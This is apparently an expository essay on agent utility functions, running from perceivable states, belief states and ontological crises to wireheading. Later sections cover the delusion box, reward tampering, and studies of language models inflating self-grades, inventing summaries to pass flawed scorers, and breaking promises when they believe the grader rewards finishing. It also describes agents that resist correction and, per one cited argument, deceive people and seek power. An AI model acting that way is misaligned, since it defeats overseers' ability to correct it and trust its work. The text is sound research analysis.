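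They make an exception for agents with identical interests, because they think each can safely pursue its own reward and the environment stays stable. This seems too strong. Two drivers on a road without traffic rules might both get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. If they start on different sides and each adapts to what the other did last time, both switch and are on different sides again, and this could continue indefinitely even though their interests are identical.

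The second method avoids treating a changing agent as a fixed part of the world, but it requires much more information. If each user has two actions, two users have 4 joint actions, while 30 users have more than a billion. Yang and Wang describe a common remedy of assuming that an agent's reward depends only on its neighbours' actions.

The designer must also decide how to divide rewards that the agents earn together. Vidal warns that an equal division can reward agents for bad actions. Suppose ten robots share their earnings equally, and each delivery earns 10 units of utility, but the robot that makes it loses 2. The delivery adds only 1 to that robot's share, so it does better by staying idle, and so do the other nine. This is the protocol game with ten players. Vidal prefers to reward each agent in proportion to its contribution. A robot that received the full 10 for its own delivery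 would gain 8 by making it.

Even with suitable rewards, an agent can learn the effects of joint actions only if it finds out what the others did. Yang and Wang rank the assumptions that learning methods make about what agents know. At one end, agents observe only the reward for their own action, and at the other, they already know the game's equilibrium. Yang and Wang consider it more realistic to assume that an agent can observe other agents' actions than that it can observe their rewards. User 1 may be able to find out which version of TCP her colleague has installed, but to put weight on his utility, she must also know how much his delays bother him.

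## A robot with one light sensor and why utility covers perceivable states

What an agent can find out also limits its utility function under Vidal's definition. His robot with a single light sensor, which reads 1 when it is bright and 0 when it is dark, has a function with only two entries, such as

$$u(0) = 5, \qquad u(1) = 10$$

Now add a door that the robot can push but cannot sense, and suppose that the light does not depend on the door.

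| World state | Sensor reading | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, door open | 0 | 5 |
| Dark, door shut | 0 | 5 |
| Bright, door open | 1 | 10 |
| Bright, door shut | 1 | 10 |

The world has four states, but the robot's sensor has only two readings. The utility function assigns one number to each reading, so it cannot give different numbers to a bright room with the door open and a bright room with the door shut.

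### How a sensor groups world states

*Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter on agent design, describes perception as a function

$$\text{see} : W \to P$$

where W is the set of world states and P is the set of percepts. World states that produce the same percept belong to the same class, or perceivable state. The chapter's example is a thermostat in a world with two facts: whether the room is warm enough, and whether John Major is Prime Minister. These facts make four world states, but the thermostat has only two percepts, so a cold room under John Major is the same to it as a cold room under anyone else. The coarser the classes, the less effective the agent's perception. An agent with a single class perceives nothing, while an agent with a separate class for every world state is omniscient.

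In this notation, Vidal's definition allows a utility function U over world states only if it has the form

$$U(w) = u(\text{see}(w))$$

This restriction causes problems for teams whose members have different sensors. Suppose a second robot can sense the door but not the light, and a designer wants both robots to share one utility function so that they cooperate fully. The first robot can't sense the door, so its function must give "bright, open" and "bright, shut" the same number. The second can't sense the light, so its function must give "bright, open" the same number as "dark, open", and "bright, shut" the same number as "dark, shut". A shared function must therefore give all four states the same number, which means the robots can share one only if they are indifferent among all four states.

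### The case for the restriction

A robot can calculate its utilities only from its inputs. If the designer assigned a utility of 14 to a bright room with the door shut and 10 to a bright room with the door open, a robot whose light sensor read 1 in both rooms could not tell which utility applied.

The extra entries for the door's position may also seem to add nothing to an account of the robot's behaviour. The robot's program chooses actions from sensor readings alone, so it can never respond to the door's position, for example by pushing the door only when it is open.

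Small sets of states are also practical. A robot with a ten-by-ten grid of light sensors, each reading 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to write down a utility for each. Vidal says that most agents therefore map their raw inputs to a smaller set of states, and that creating this mapping can be challenging because it requires a deep understanding of the problem.

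For example, suppose the robot's sensor reads brightness from 0 to 9, and the designer maps readings of 0 to 4 to "dark" and 5 to 9 to "bright". This mapping is enough to tell day from night. But if the robot has to read labels, which takes a brightness of 8, the mapping makes a reading of 5 count as just as good as an 8, so the robot has no reason to switch on a second lamp.

A mapping can also lose information that the robot needs for prediction. Suppose the light comes from a battery lamp that dims by one unit an hour. At a reading of 9 the room will still be bright in an hour, while at a reading of 5 it will be dark. The probability T(bright, wait, dark) is therefore 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and the robot cannot work out when to fetch a new battery. To avoid both problems, a mapping φ should merge two inputs x and y only if they have the same utility and if, for every action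 a and every merged state s′,

$$\sum_{z:\,\phi(z)=s'} T(x, a, z) = \sum_{z:\,\phi(z)=s'} T(y, a, z)$$

Both inputs must lead to each merged state with the same probability. A designer can check this only by knowing how the environment behaves, which may be why Vidal asks for deep understanding.

### Acting for the sake of something unseen

Suppose the designer also wants the door shut. A shut door is worth 4 and an open one is worth 0, added to the value of the light. The robot believes there is a 50% chance that the door is shut. Pushing an open door shuts it 60% of the time, and pushing a shut door does nothing.

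If the robot does not push, the door's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. If it pushes, the probability that the door is shut rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The robot should push, even though it will never learn whether the push shut the door.

A function of the light reading alone gives both options the same expected utility. If pushing also used electricity worth 0.1, a robot with that function would not push, while a robot that valued the shut door still would, so an onlooker could tell them apart. The robot cannot limit its pushing to times when the door is open, which is the correct part of the argument that the extra entries are pointless. But the utilities of the hidden states still affect its choice between pushing and not pushing.

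A defender of the restriction might add a bonus of 1.2 for pushing, since the robot knows what it has done. This gives the right answer as long as the robot's belief stays at 50%, but if another agent reports that the door is already shut, the robot will still push to get the bonus.

People often act for the sake of things they cannot currently see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. He can't hear them, so he thinks they are resting and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his observations, but he cares about the dogs themselves.

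### Belief states

Vidal deals with unseen states a few pages after his definition. He uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to model robots that cannot see behind walls or hear soft sounds. Instead of the current world state, the agent has a belief state b, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. For example, it might think it is equally likely to be in any of several rooms but certainly not outdoors.

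After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent calculates a new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \alpha\, O(s', o) \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The sum is the probability that the agent's action has led to state s′, calculated before the new observation. O(s′, o) is the probability of receiving observation o in that state, and α rescales the updated probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For the robot's push, the sum gives 0.8 for shut and 0.2 for open. If the light doesn't depend on the door, O is the same for both positions and the belief stays at 0.8. But suppose light from the corridor makes the sensor read bright 90% of the time when the door is open and 30% when it is shut. If the sensor reads dark after the push, the products are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for shut and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for open. Dividing by their total, 0.58, gives a probability of about 97% that the door is shut. If the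 sensor reads bright, the same calculation gives about 57%.

Vidal then defines the reward of a belief as

$$\rho(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s)$$

where r(s) is the reward for being in state s. Counting only the door's value, this is about 3.86 after a dark reading and 2.29 after a bright one. The sensor reads dark with probability 0.58, so the average is 0.58 × 3.86 + 0.42 × 2.29 ≈ 3.2, the same as before the robot looked. Looking cannot raise the average, because it doesn't move the door.

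This preserves the valid part of the argument for restricting utility to perceivable states, because the robot can calculate ρ(b) at any time. Its belief depends only on its percepts, its own actions and its model of the surroundings. But the value 4 is assigned to the door being shut, which the robot never perceives. Two robots with different sensors can also share the same function r, although their beliefs will often differ. Vidal's reward functions therefore go beyond the perceivable states to which his own definition limits utility. The definition suits the simpler model he presents first, in which the agent always knows the current state.

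A belief is a kind of memory. *Intelligent Agents* describes agents that update an internal state after each percept, and points out that an agent responding to its whole sequence of percepts could do anything they can. The value of a belief therefore depends on the robot's history as well as its latest reading.

Belief states also have drawbacks. The robot needs the probabilities T and O and an initial belief, and it may have no way to correct them. If the door is stuck and the light doesn't depend on the door, the robot will keep believing that its pushes work 60% of the time.

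Beliefs also vary continuously, so this robot has infinitely many belief states even though its door has only two positions. Vidal says that the available algorithms divide beliefs into regions and assign an action to each region. Suppose each push reduces utility by 0.6. If b is the probability that the door is already shut, a push adds an average of 0.6 × (1 − b) × 4 = 2.4(1 − b) to the door's value. This gain exceeds the 0.6 lost when b is below 0.75, so a robot that plans only one step ahead has two regions and pushes only when it is less than 75% sure that the door is shut.

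### What it is worth to find out

An agent with hidden states in its model can also work out how much it would gain by learning about them. In one of Vidal's examples, a robot thinks it is in the middle of a plateau, which is state s, until another agent tells it that it is near a precipice, which is state t. The value of this information is

$$E[u_i, t, \pi_i(t)] - E[u_i, t, \pi_i(s)]$$

where π(t) is the action the robot takes if it thinks it is in t, and π(s) is the action it takes if it thinks it is in s.

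Suppose driving straight ahead is worth 10 on the plateau. Near the precipice, it has a 20% chance of a fall worth −100, so its expected utility there is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A detour is worth 6 in either place. The message makes the robot take the detour instead of driving straight ahead, so it is worth 6 − (−12) = 18. The message has this value even though it lowers the robot's own expectation from 10 to 6, because both terms of the formula use the true state.

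The formula applies once the robot knows the message, so to decide whether a sensor reading is worth getting, the robot has to average over what the reading might show. If the robot thinks it has a 10% chance of being near the precipice, driving straight ahead has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−12) = 7.8, which is better than the detour. With a perfect sensor, it would drive straight ahead on the plateau and take the detour near the precipice, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The reading is therefore worth up to 1.8.

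The same calculation shows how much the robot gains by checking whether the door is open before it pushes. If it believes there is a 50% chance that the door is open, and each push reduces its utility by 0.6, its best option without looking is to push, which is worth 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6. If it could look first, it would push only an open door and avoid the 0.6 loss half the time, so looking is worth 0.3. For a robot whose utility depends only on the light, looking is worth nothing if the door does not affect the light, because the robot would act the same way whatever it saw.

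### Learning the value of hidden things

So far a designer has told the robot that a shut door is worth 4. Many agents have to learn such numbers from rewards, and an agent may not receive any signal about a door it can't see. Researchers study this problem with monitored Markov decision processes. According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), these can hide the reward, whereas a POMDP hides part of the state.

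*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded by a human supervisor. If the supervisor leaves, the agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent's goal is to maximise the rewards its actions earn, including those it does not observe. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the best policy is to move to the rightmost cell without turning monitoring on, so the agent earns a reward there without seeing it.

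An agent can learn such a policy if it can observe every reward under some conditions, for example by paying for monitoring during practice. If it can never observe some reward, it can't learn from practice whether to seek or avoid the action that earns it. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches a snake if it goes right and gold bars if it goes up. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. They propose that it assume the worst and go up.

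This rule is hard to combine with learning. A learning agent usually explores because it is optimistic about actions it hasn't tried enough, so it would keep going left forever, since going left never reveals the reward. But an agent that assumed the worst from the start might avoid actions whose rewards are difficult but possible to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs a separate exploration procedure to observe every reward it can, and assumes the lowest possible value for those it has never seen. In more than 48 benchmarks, it reached good policies faster than earlier algorithms.

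If a robot could see the door but never observed a reward for the door's position, this rule would assign the same lowest value to "open" and "shut", and the robot would have no reason to push. Learning from rewards alone therefore imposes a restriction similar to Vidal's. A robot can have preferences about something without observing any reward for it, but only if it gets the values from another source, such as a designer.

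Asking people for the values can fail for a similar reason. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay, imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person probably won't notice it in the pictures and will rank the worlds about equally, despite preferring the one without the genocide. A function fitted to these answers would represent preferences between sets of pictures rather than between worlds.

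### When the set of states changes

If an engineer adds a door sensor to the robot whose utility depends only on its light reading, the robot's set of perceivable states grows from two to four. The old utility function assigns a number to "bright" but not to "bright, open" or "bright, shut".

The robot could give both new states the old value of 10, which would mean that it sees the door but does not care about it. Alternatively, it could treat the 10 as an average. If the door was shut in half of all bright states, then

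$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u(\text{bright, shut}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(\text{bright, open}) = 10$$

Values of 12 and 8 satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 12, so the old function doesn't even determine whether the robot should prefer the door open or shut.

A utility function over world states avoids this problem because it already has values for both positions of the door. The new sensor changes only the observation probabilities O, which makes the robot's beliefs more accurate. But this kind of function has a different problem if the agent discovers that its list of world states was wrong.

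In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal would no longer refer to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment.

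De Blanc mentions that defining utility over percepts would avoid the crisis that a new model causes for utility over world states, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent may try to manipulate a signal that only stands for it. The solution also works only if the sensors stay the same, which de Blanc assumes, leaving the case of replaced sensors to later work.

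De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the old function into the new model. A map φ gives, for each new state x, the probability φ(y | x) that it corresponds to each old state y. The new utility is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_y \phi(y \mid x)\, U_{\text{old}}(y)$$

To find φ, he also looks for a map in the opposite direction and chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other. For example, a program can translate a new state into old ones, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The closer the translated result is to the new model's prediction, the better the maps. He also compares the percepts the two models predict.

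He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random maps between the old and new cells and improved them in small steps. The best map from ten runs matched the cells as follows. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, in which utility rises by 1 with each old cell.

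| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| New utility, original goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility, rising goal | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The agent still aims for the right end, as most people would expect. But this is an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached that end, so a function over percepts would have given the same result. With the rising goal, the translation makes the two steps in the middle of the corridor worth half as much as the steps at the ends. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

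One critic objects that this sort of translation can produce a utility function shaped like a staircase. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with ten positions, and then finds that each position consists of ten smaller ones. If the map assigns each small position to the old one that contains it, the agent gains no utility from nine out of ten steps. One reply is that de Blanc's map uses probabilities, which can smooth out the jumps, as they partly do for the third cell in the corridor.

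The critic would instead choose the smoothest, most symmetrical or simplest function whose average within each old state equals the old utility. This would settle the bright room case, probably by giving 10 to both positions of the door. But someone has to decide how much smoothness and simplicity should count. In the critic's example, a robot avoids risks with one resource and then discovers another. Its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should avoid risks with the new resource too.

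Hibbard proposes giving the agent a description of what to value and letting it find the match in whatever model it learns. The agent first infers a model q from its history h of actions and observations. Its utility is then an average over the hidden histories z that the model allows:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

This works like Vidal's reward of a belief, except that the agent learns the model itself. In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the hidden one. The visible variables usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, so they cannot produce this cycle on their own, and the agent can infer that there is a third. The hidden variable always has the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so the agent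 can work it out without ever seeing it.

The designer's description in this example is just "the environment variable that is not observed". Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps learning until something does. This approach is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the surroundings. A description may also miss cases that a better model reveals. If the robot discovers that its door can also be ajar, "4 for shut and 0 for open" assigns no utility to an ajar door.

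*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an online essay, stays close to expected utility theory but rejects a version of it called reductive utility, in which the function covers complete descriptions of the universe in terms of basic physics. The alternative assigns values directly to events, such as the door's being shut. The value of an event must equal the average value of the more specific events it includes, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot learns that a shut door may be locked or unlocked, the new values V must satisfy

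$$4 = P(\text{locked} \mid \text{shut})\, V(\text{locked}) + P(\text{unlocked} \mid \text{shut})\, V(\text{unlocked})$$

The robot can therefore have preferences about doors before it has a complete list of the ways a door can be. But, as with the bright room, it has only one equation for two unknown values, so it needs another source for those values. A reviewer of the essay complains that it does not explain how an agent should revise its values after new observations. The reviewer would rather keep a utility function over familiar things such as people, and have the agent learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave.

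## An agent that can alter its own observations

Vidal's light robot gets a utility of 10 when its sensor reads 1 and 5 when it reads 0. If the robot has a torch, it can hold the torch against its sensor and get a utility of 10 while the room stays dark, although the designer presumably wanted a bright room. The robot's choice correctly maximizes its utility and is consistent with the axioms. Its utility function covers only states it can perceive, and the torch is an easy way to reach the better one.

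Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food and sleep to press a button that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains.

### The delusion box

In 2011 the computer scientists Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a general version of the torch. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. If the rest of the world sends the observation e at time t, the agent receives

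$$o_t = d_t(e_t)$$

where d is a program that the agent writes. Each of the agent's actions therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action on the world. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The light robot's program would be "replace every reading with 1".

Ring and Orseau consider four types of agent, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

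- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It counts all steps equally up to a fixed horizon.
- A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet a goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
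- A knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories it considered improbable, because these rule out the most theories about its environment.

They argue that every type except the knowledge-seeking agent will use the box.

Hibbard sets out the argument for the reinforcement-learning agent. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward if it doesn't use the box. A working box can deliver a reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least P. If the agent ignores the box, it gets r on average if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so this is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

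$$P > rP + (1 - P)$$

Adding P to both sides and subtracting rP gives (2 − r)P > 1, so

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, for an agent with an average reward of 0.6. It is 0.5 for an agent that earns nothing without the box, and about 0.91 for one that earns 0.9. The threshold is below 1 for any r below 1, so even an agent that does its task very well will switch to the box if it becomes sure enough that the box exists.

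The agent may switch sooner, because the argument relies on the generous assumption that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. If it would earn 0.6 in either world, it should use the box once P exceeds 0.6.

Ring and Orseau write these arguments formally, but Hibbard remarks that they are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves mostly call them "statements" and "arguments". They assume, for example, that the agent has explored enough to raise P as high as necessary, which might not be true of a robot that never picks up its torch.

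The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence to use the box. Suppose three observations would satisfy its goal, but producing them without the box takes ten steps. Using the box is worth at least P/2³ and not using it is worth at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 1/128. If the agent can satisfy its goal just as quickly without the box, this argument gives it no reason to use the box.

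A prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show an endless row of zeros, which it will predict perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works, and they conclude only that it won't use the box consistently. They still suggest that knowledge-seeking agents may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Hibbard objects that this utility function is too specialised for designers who want something else done. For example, a knowledge-seeking delivery robot would deliver parcels only if it learned something by doing so.

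Ring and Orseau compare using the box to drug use. The reinforcement-learning agent is better off than a human addict in one respect, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe their environment.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent that can always use the box to give itself a reward of 1 can then lose reward only by becoming a different agent. In the special case they analyse, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to advanced AI. It argues that tampering is the rational choice for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously, and that such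 an agent would deceive people and seek power to stop them from interfering. This conclusion assumes that the agent's utility is the reward it will actually receive, an assumption that a designer can reject.

### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the model that the agent learns, as in his example of the hidden variable, rather than directly from its observations. Suppose the light robot believes there is a 30% chance that the room is bright. If it holds the torch against its sensor, the sensor will read 1 whether the room is bright or dark, so the robot's belief stays at 30%. The torch therefore doesn't raise its expected utility, which is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 either way. If the torch drains the battery at all, the robot should leave it off and look for a lamp that lights the room.

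In one of Hibbard's example environments, a delusion box makes the agent worse off. Hibbard describes the environment with true-or-false variables, but it works like a lamp that is either red or green. The lamp's colour is reset at random every four steps, so it may stay the same. At each step, the agent guesses the lamp's next colour and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. The agent can also switch on the delusion box, which shows it any colour it chooses instead of the lamp's.

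If the agent watches the lamp, it is certain of the next colour on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the lamp and guesses correctly half the time. An agent whose utility depended on the colour it saw could always be right by setting the box to show whatever it had just guessed.

| The agent's guess has to match | Average utility, box off | Average utility, box always on |
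|---|---|---|
| The colour the agent observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp's colour in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The second agent must first learn that the lamp is distinct from what it sees. Hibbard gives it a training period with a different utility function, which rewards it for learning how the environment works. During this period it can switch the box on for a step or two just after the lamp has changed. When it switches the box off, it sees the same colour it saw before switching the box on. Something other than its observation must have stored that colour, so its model needs a separate variable for the lamp.

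Hibbard's general explanation, that such an agent must keep observing because it needs accurate estimates to get high utility, is a little too strong. The agent with the lamp needs to look only once every four steps, right after the random choice, so it could use the box on the other three without losing utility. Hibbard also notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. In these cases the agent has no reason to avoid the box, but using it wouldn't help either, because altering what the agent sees doesn't change the state of the lamp.

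The agent might instead replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't if it judges the change by its present function. Suppose the light robot could adopt a function that gives 10 to dark rooms as well as lit ones. It would then stop lighting rooms. Its present function gives dark rooms only 5, so it would reject the change. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement.

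Hibbard acknowledges limits to his approach. As before, the designer's description has to match something in the learned model. In the lamp example, the description is "the environment variable that is observed", and exactly one variable fits. He shows that agents avoid the box in two examples but does not prove it for any broad class of agents. *Model-based Utility Functions* ends by warning that an agent may make mistakes or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

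The model also has to be accurate. If the robot wrongly believes that its torch lights the whole room, it will still use the torch, but by mistake rather than because it prefers the reading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page about the proposal, accepts this but argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

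An agent whose utility function depends on what people value could increase its utility by changing the people so that they are easier to please. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people have at another, so that the agent gains nothing by changing them.

### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

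Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent can change the program that calculates its reward, or it can leave the program alone and feed it false information. The torch is an example of the second kind, as is a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

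In one example of tampering with the reward program, an agent moves around a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program wrongly rewards rocks more than diamonds. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the program, or step on switches that change what rocks and diamonds are worth. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

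One solution, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to make the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. If θₜ is the function in force at time t, an agent planning at time k maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t; \theta_t)$$

Changing the function then earns nothing directly. But if the agent foresees that a different function would change its later behaviour, it will protect the one it has. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Hibbard's proof has the same awkward consequence, because an agent that refuses to change its utility function will also keep a mistaken one. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its later actions would follow its current function, even if that function changes. This agent neither touches the switches nor avoids the user, and it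 ends up collecting diamonds.

As an example of false inputs, they imagine an agent that tapes little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. They treat Hibbard's remedy as a reward based on the agent's beliefs, and add that for it to work, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, and the reward program must read the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still used the old encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour.

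Under assumptions of this kind, Everitt and colleagues can design agents that have no incentive to tamper. They stress that such an agent may still have a badly specified reward. Suppose a designer wants light in occupied rooms but rewards the robot for light in any room. The robot may leave the lamps on all night in an empty building, even though its sensor is accurate. A better reward function would fix this, but it would not help with the torch if the reward still depended only on the sensor's reading.

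### Agents that scored well without doing the task

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built something close to a delusion box. They trained small language models to complete a task and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, a model that wrote summaries reached an average reward of about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded for measured quality reached a quality of about 0.20.

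Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best choice if it always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r, where r is below 1. Tampering's advantage is at least 1 − r at the first step. This is Ring and Orseau's argument with P equal to 1, since the model controls its grade with certainty.

Part of the inflation had another cause, since models whose grades had no effect on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The experiment shows training pushing a model towards tampering, but not that the model values reward. Training makes whatever behaviour earned reward more likely, so a model that had only acquired a habit of writing high grades would do the same.

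An experiment on simpler agents gives a reason to distinguish an agent's reward from its aims. Metoyer (2026, *Satisfied, Not Solving*) trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving artificial needs that built up over time, and some had a button that reset these needs to zero. In one set of tests, agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet the needs could add at most 0.75 to the reward for an attempt, and on every layout he sampled, Metoyer found a way to earn more by finishing the task. The best policy presses the button once or twice and then goes to the goal. The agents' behaviour instead stayed close to random. They were not maximising their reward, so Ring and Orseau's reasoning about what a maximiser would do cannot explain this failure.

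Other models exploit gaps in what the measurement checks, without altering the measurement itself. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models in eight settings with flawed scoring rules. In one setting, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks little beyond the format of the answers. Some models invented a summary for the empty file. Every leading model they tested exploited the rules at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, the version with further reinforcement learning did so 32% to 170% more often. These results are evidence of badly specified scores, because a program that checked the content of the summaries would have caught the invented one.

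It is harder to test whether a model follows the score itself, because a model that pursues a high score often behaves like one that pursues the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed. They trained copies of it on invented documents about its grader, the program that scores its answers. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while the developer's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a task.

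A version from late in reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A badly specified score alone does not explain this difference, because the task was the same and only the model's belief about the grader and the leadership changed. The late version resembles Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent in this respect, but Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. The model also had no way to fake the grader's verdict when choosing whether to keep the promise, so this choice did not test whether it would be satisfied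 with a false verdict.

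## A robot meant to see light exactly once and what behaviour can reveal

A reward that depends only on what an agent currently perceives has another limit, even if the agent cannot tamper with anything. Suppose a robot takes two readings with its light sensor, each 1 for bright or 0 for dark, and can switch a lamp on or off before each one. Its designer wants it to see light exactly once. The sequences 01 and 10 are then equally good, and 00 and 11 are equally bad.

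A reward is a number that an agent receives at each step, and the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of these numbers over time. If the reward depends only on the current reading, it has two possible values, r(0) and r(1).

| Readings | Total reward | What the designer thinks of it |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2r(0) | bad |
| 01 | r(0) + r(1) | good |
| 10 | r(1) + r(0) | good |
| 11 | 2r(1) | bad |

Because 00 and 11 must tie, r(0) and r(1) have to be equal. All four sequences then have the same total, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. Even if 00 and 11 could differ, no values of r(0) and r(1) would make 01 beat both, because beating 00 requires r(1) to be greater than r(0) and beating 11 requires the opposite.

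The designer's preferences are rational. A utility function can represent them by giving 1 to the good sequences and 0 to the bad ones, and an agent that maximises expected utility under this function satisfies all four axioms. But this function assigns values to whole histories of what the agent saw and did. Vidal's function assigns them to single perceivable states, so it can't express a preference for seeing light exactly once.

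### Giving the robot a memory

The designer can solve the problem by having the robot count its bright readings. The first bright reading earns 1, the second earns −1, and every other reading earns 0. The totals for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, as the designer wanted. The reward still depends only on the current state, but the state now includes the count as well as the reading.

The same rewards work for longer trips because every bright reading after the second can earn 0. A trip with 20 readings has more than a million possible histories, and a utility function over histories could assign each one a different number. The counter needs only six rewards, one for each combination of the current reading and the number of earlier bright readings (none, one, or at least two).

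A world has the Markov property if the current state and the agent's action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. A Markovian reward depends only on the agent's most recent step. The robot's world has the Markov property even without the counter, because the lamp switch alone determines the next reading. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, think it reasonable that in such a world the present state should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. The light robot's present state does not, because the robot should want darkness next after a bright reading and light after a dark one, although the lamp works the same way in both cases.

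Some definitions let a Markovian reward depend on the last two states. The designer could then reward the robot whenever its reading changes. This works for two readings but not for three, because 010 and 101 each contain one change from dark to bright and one from bright to dark. Both sequences therefore get the same total reward, although only 010 contains light exactly once.

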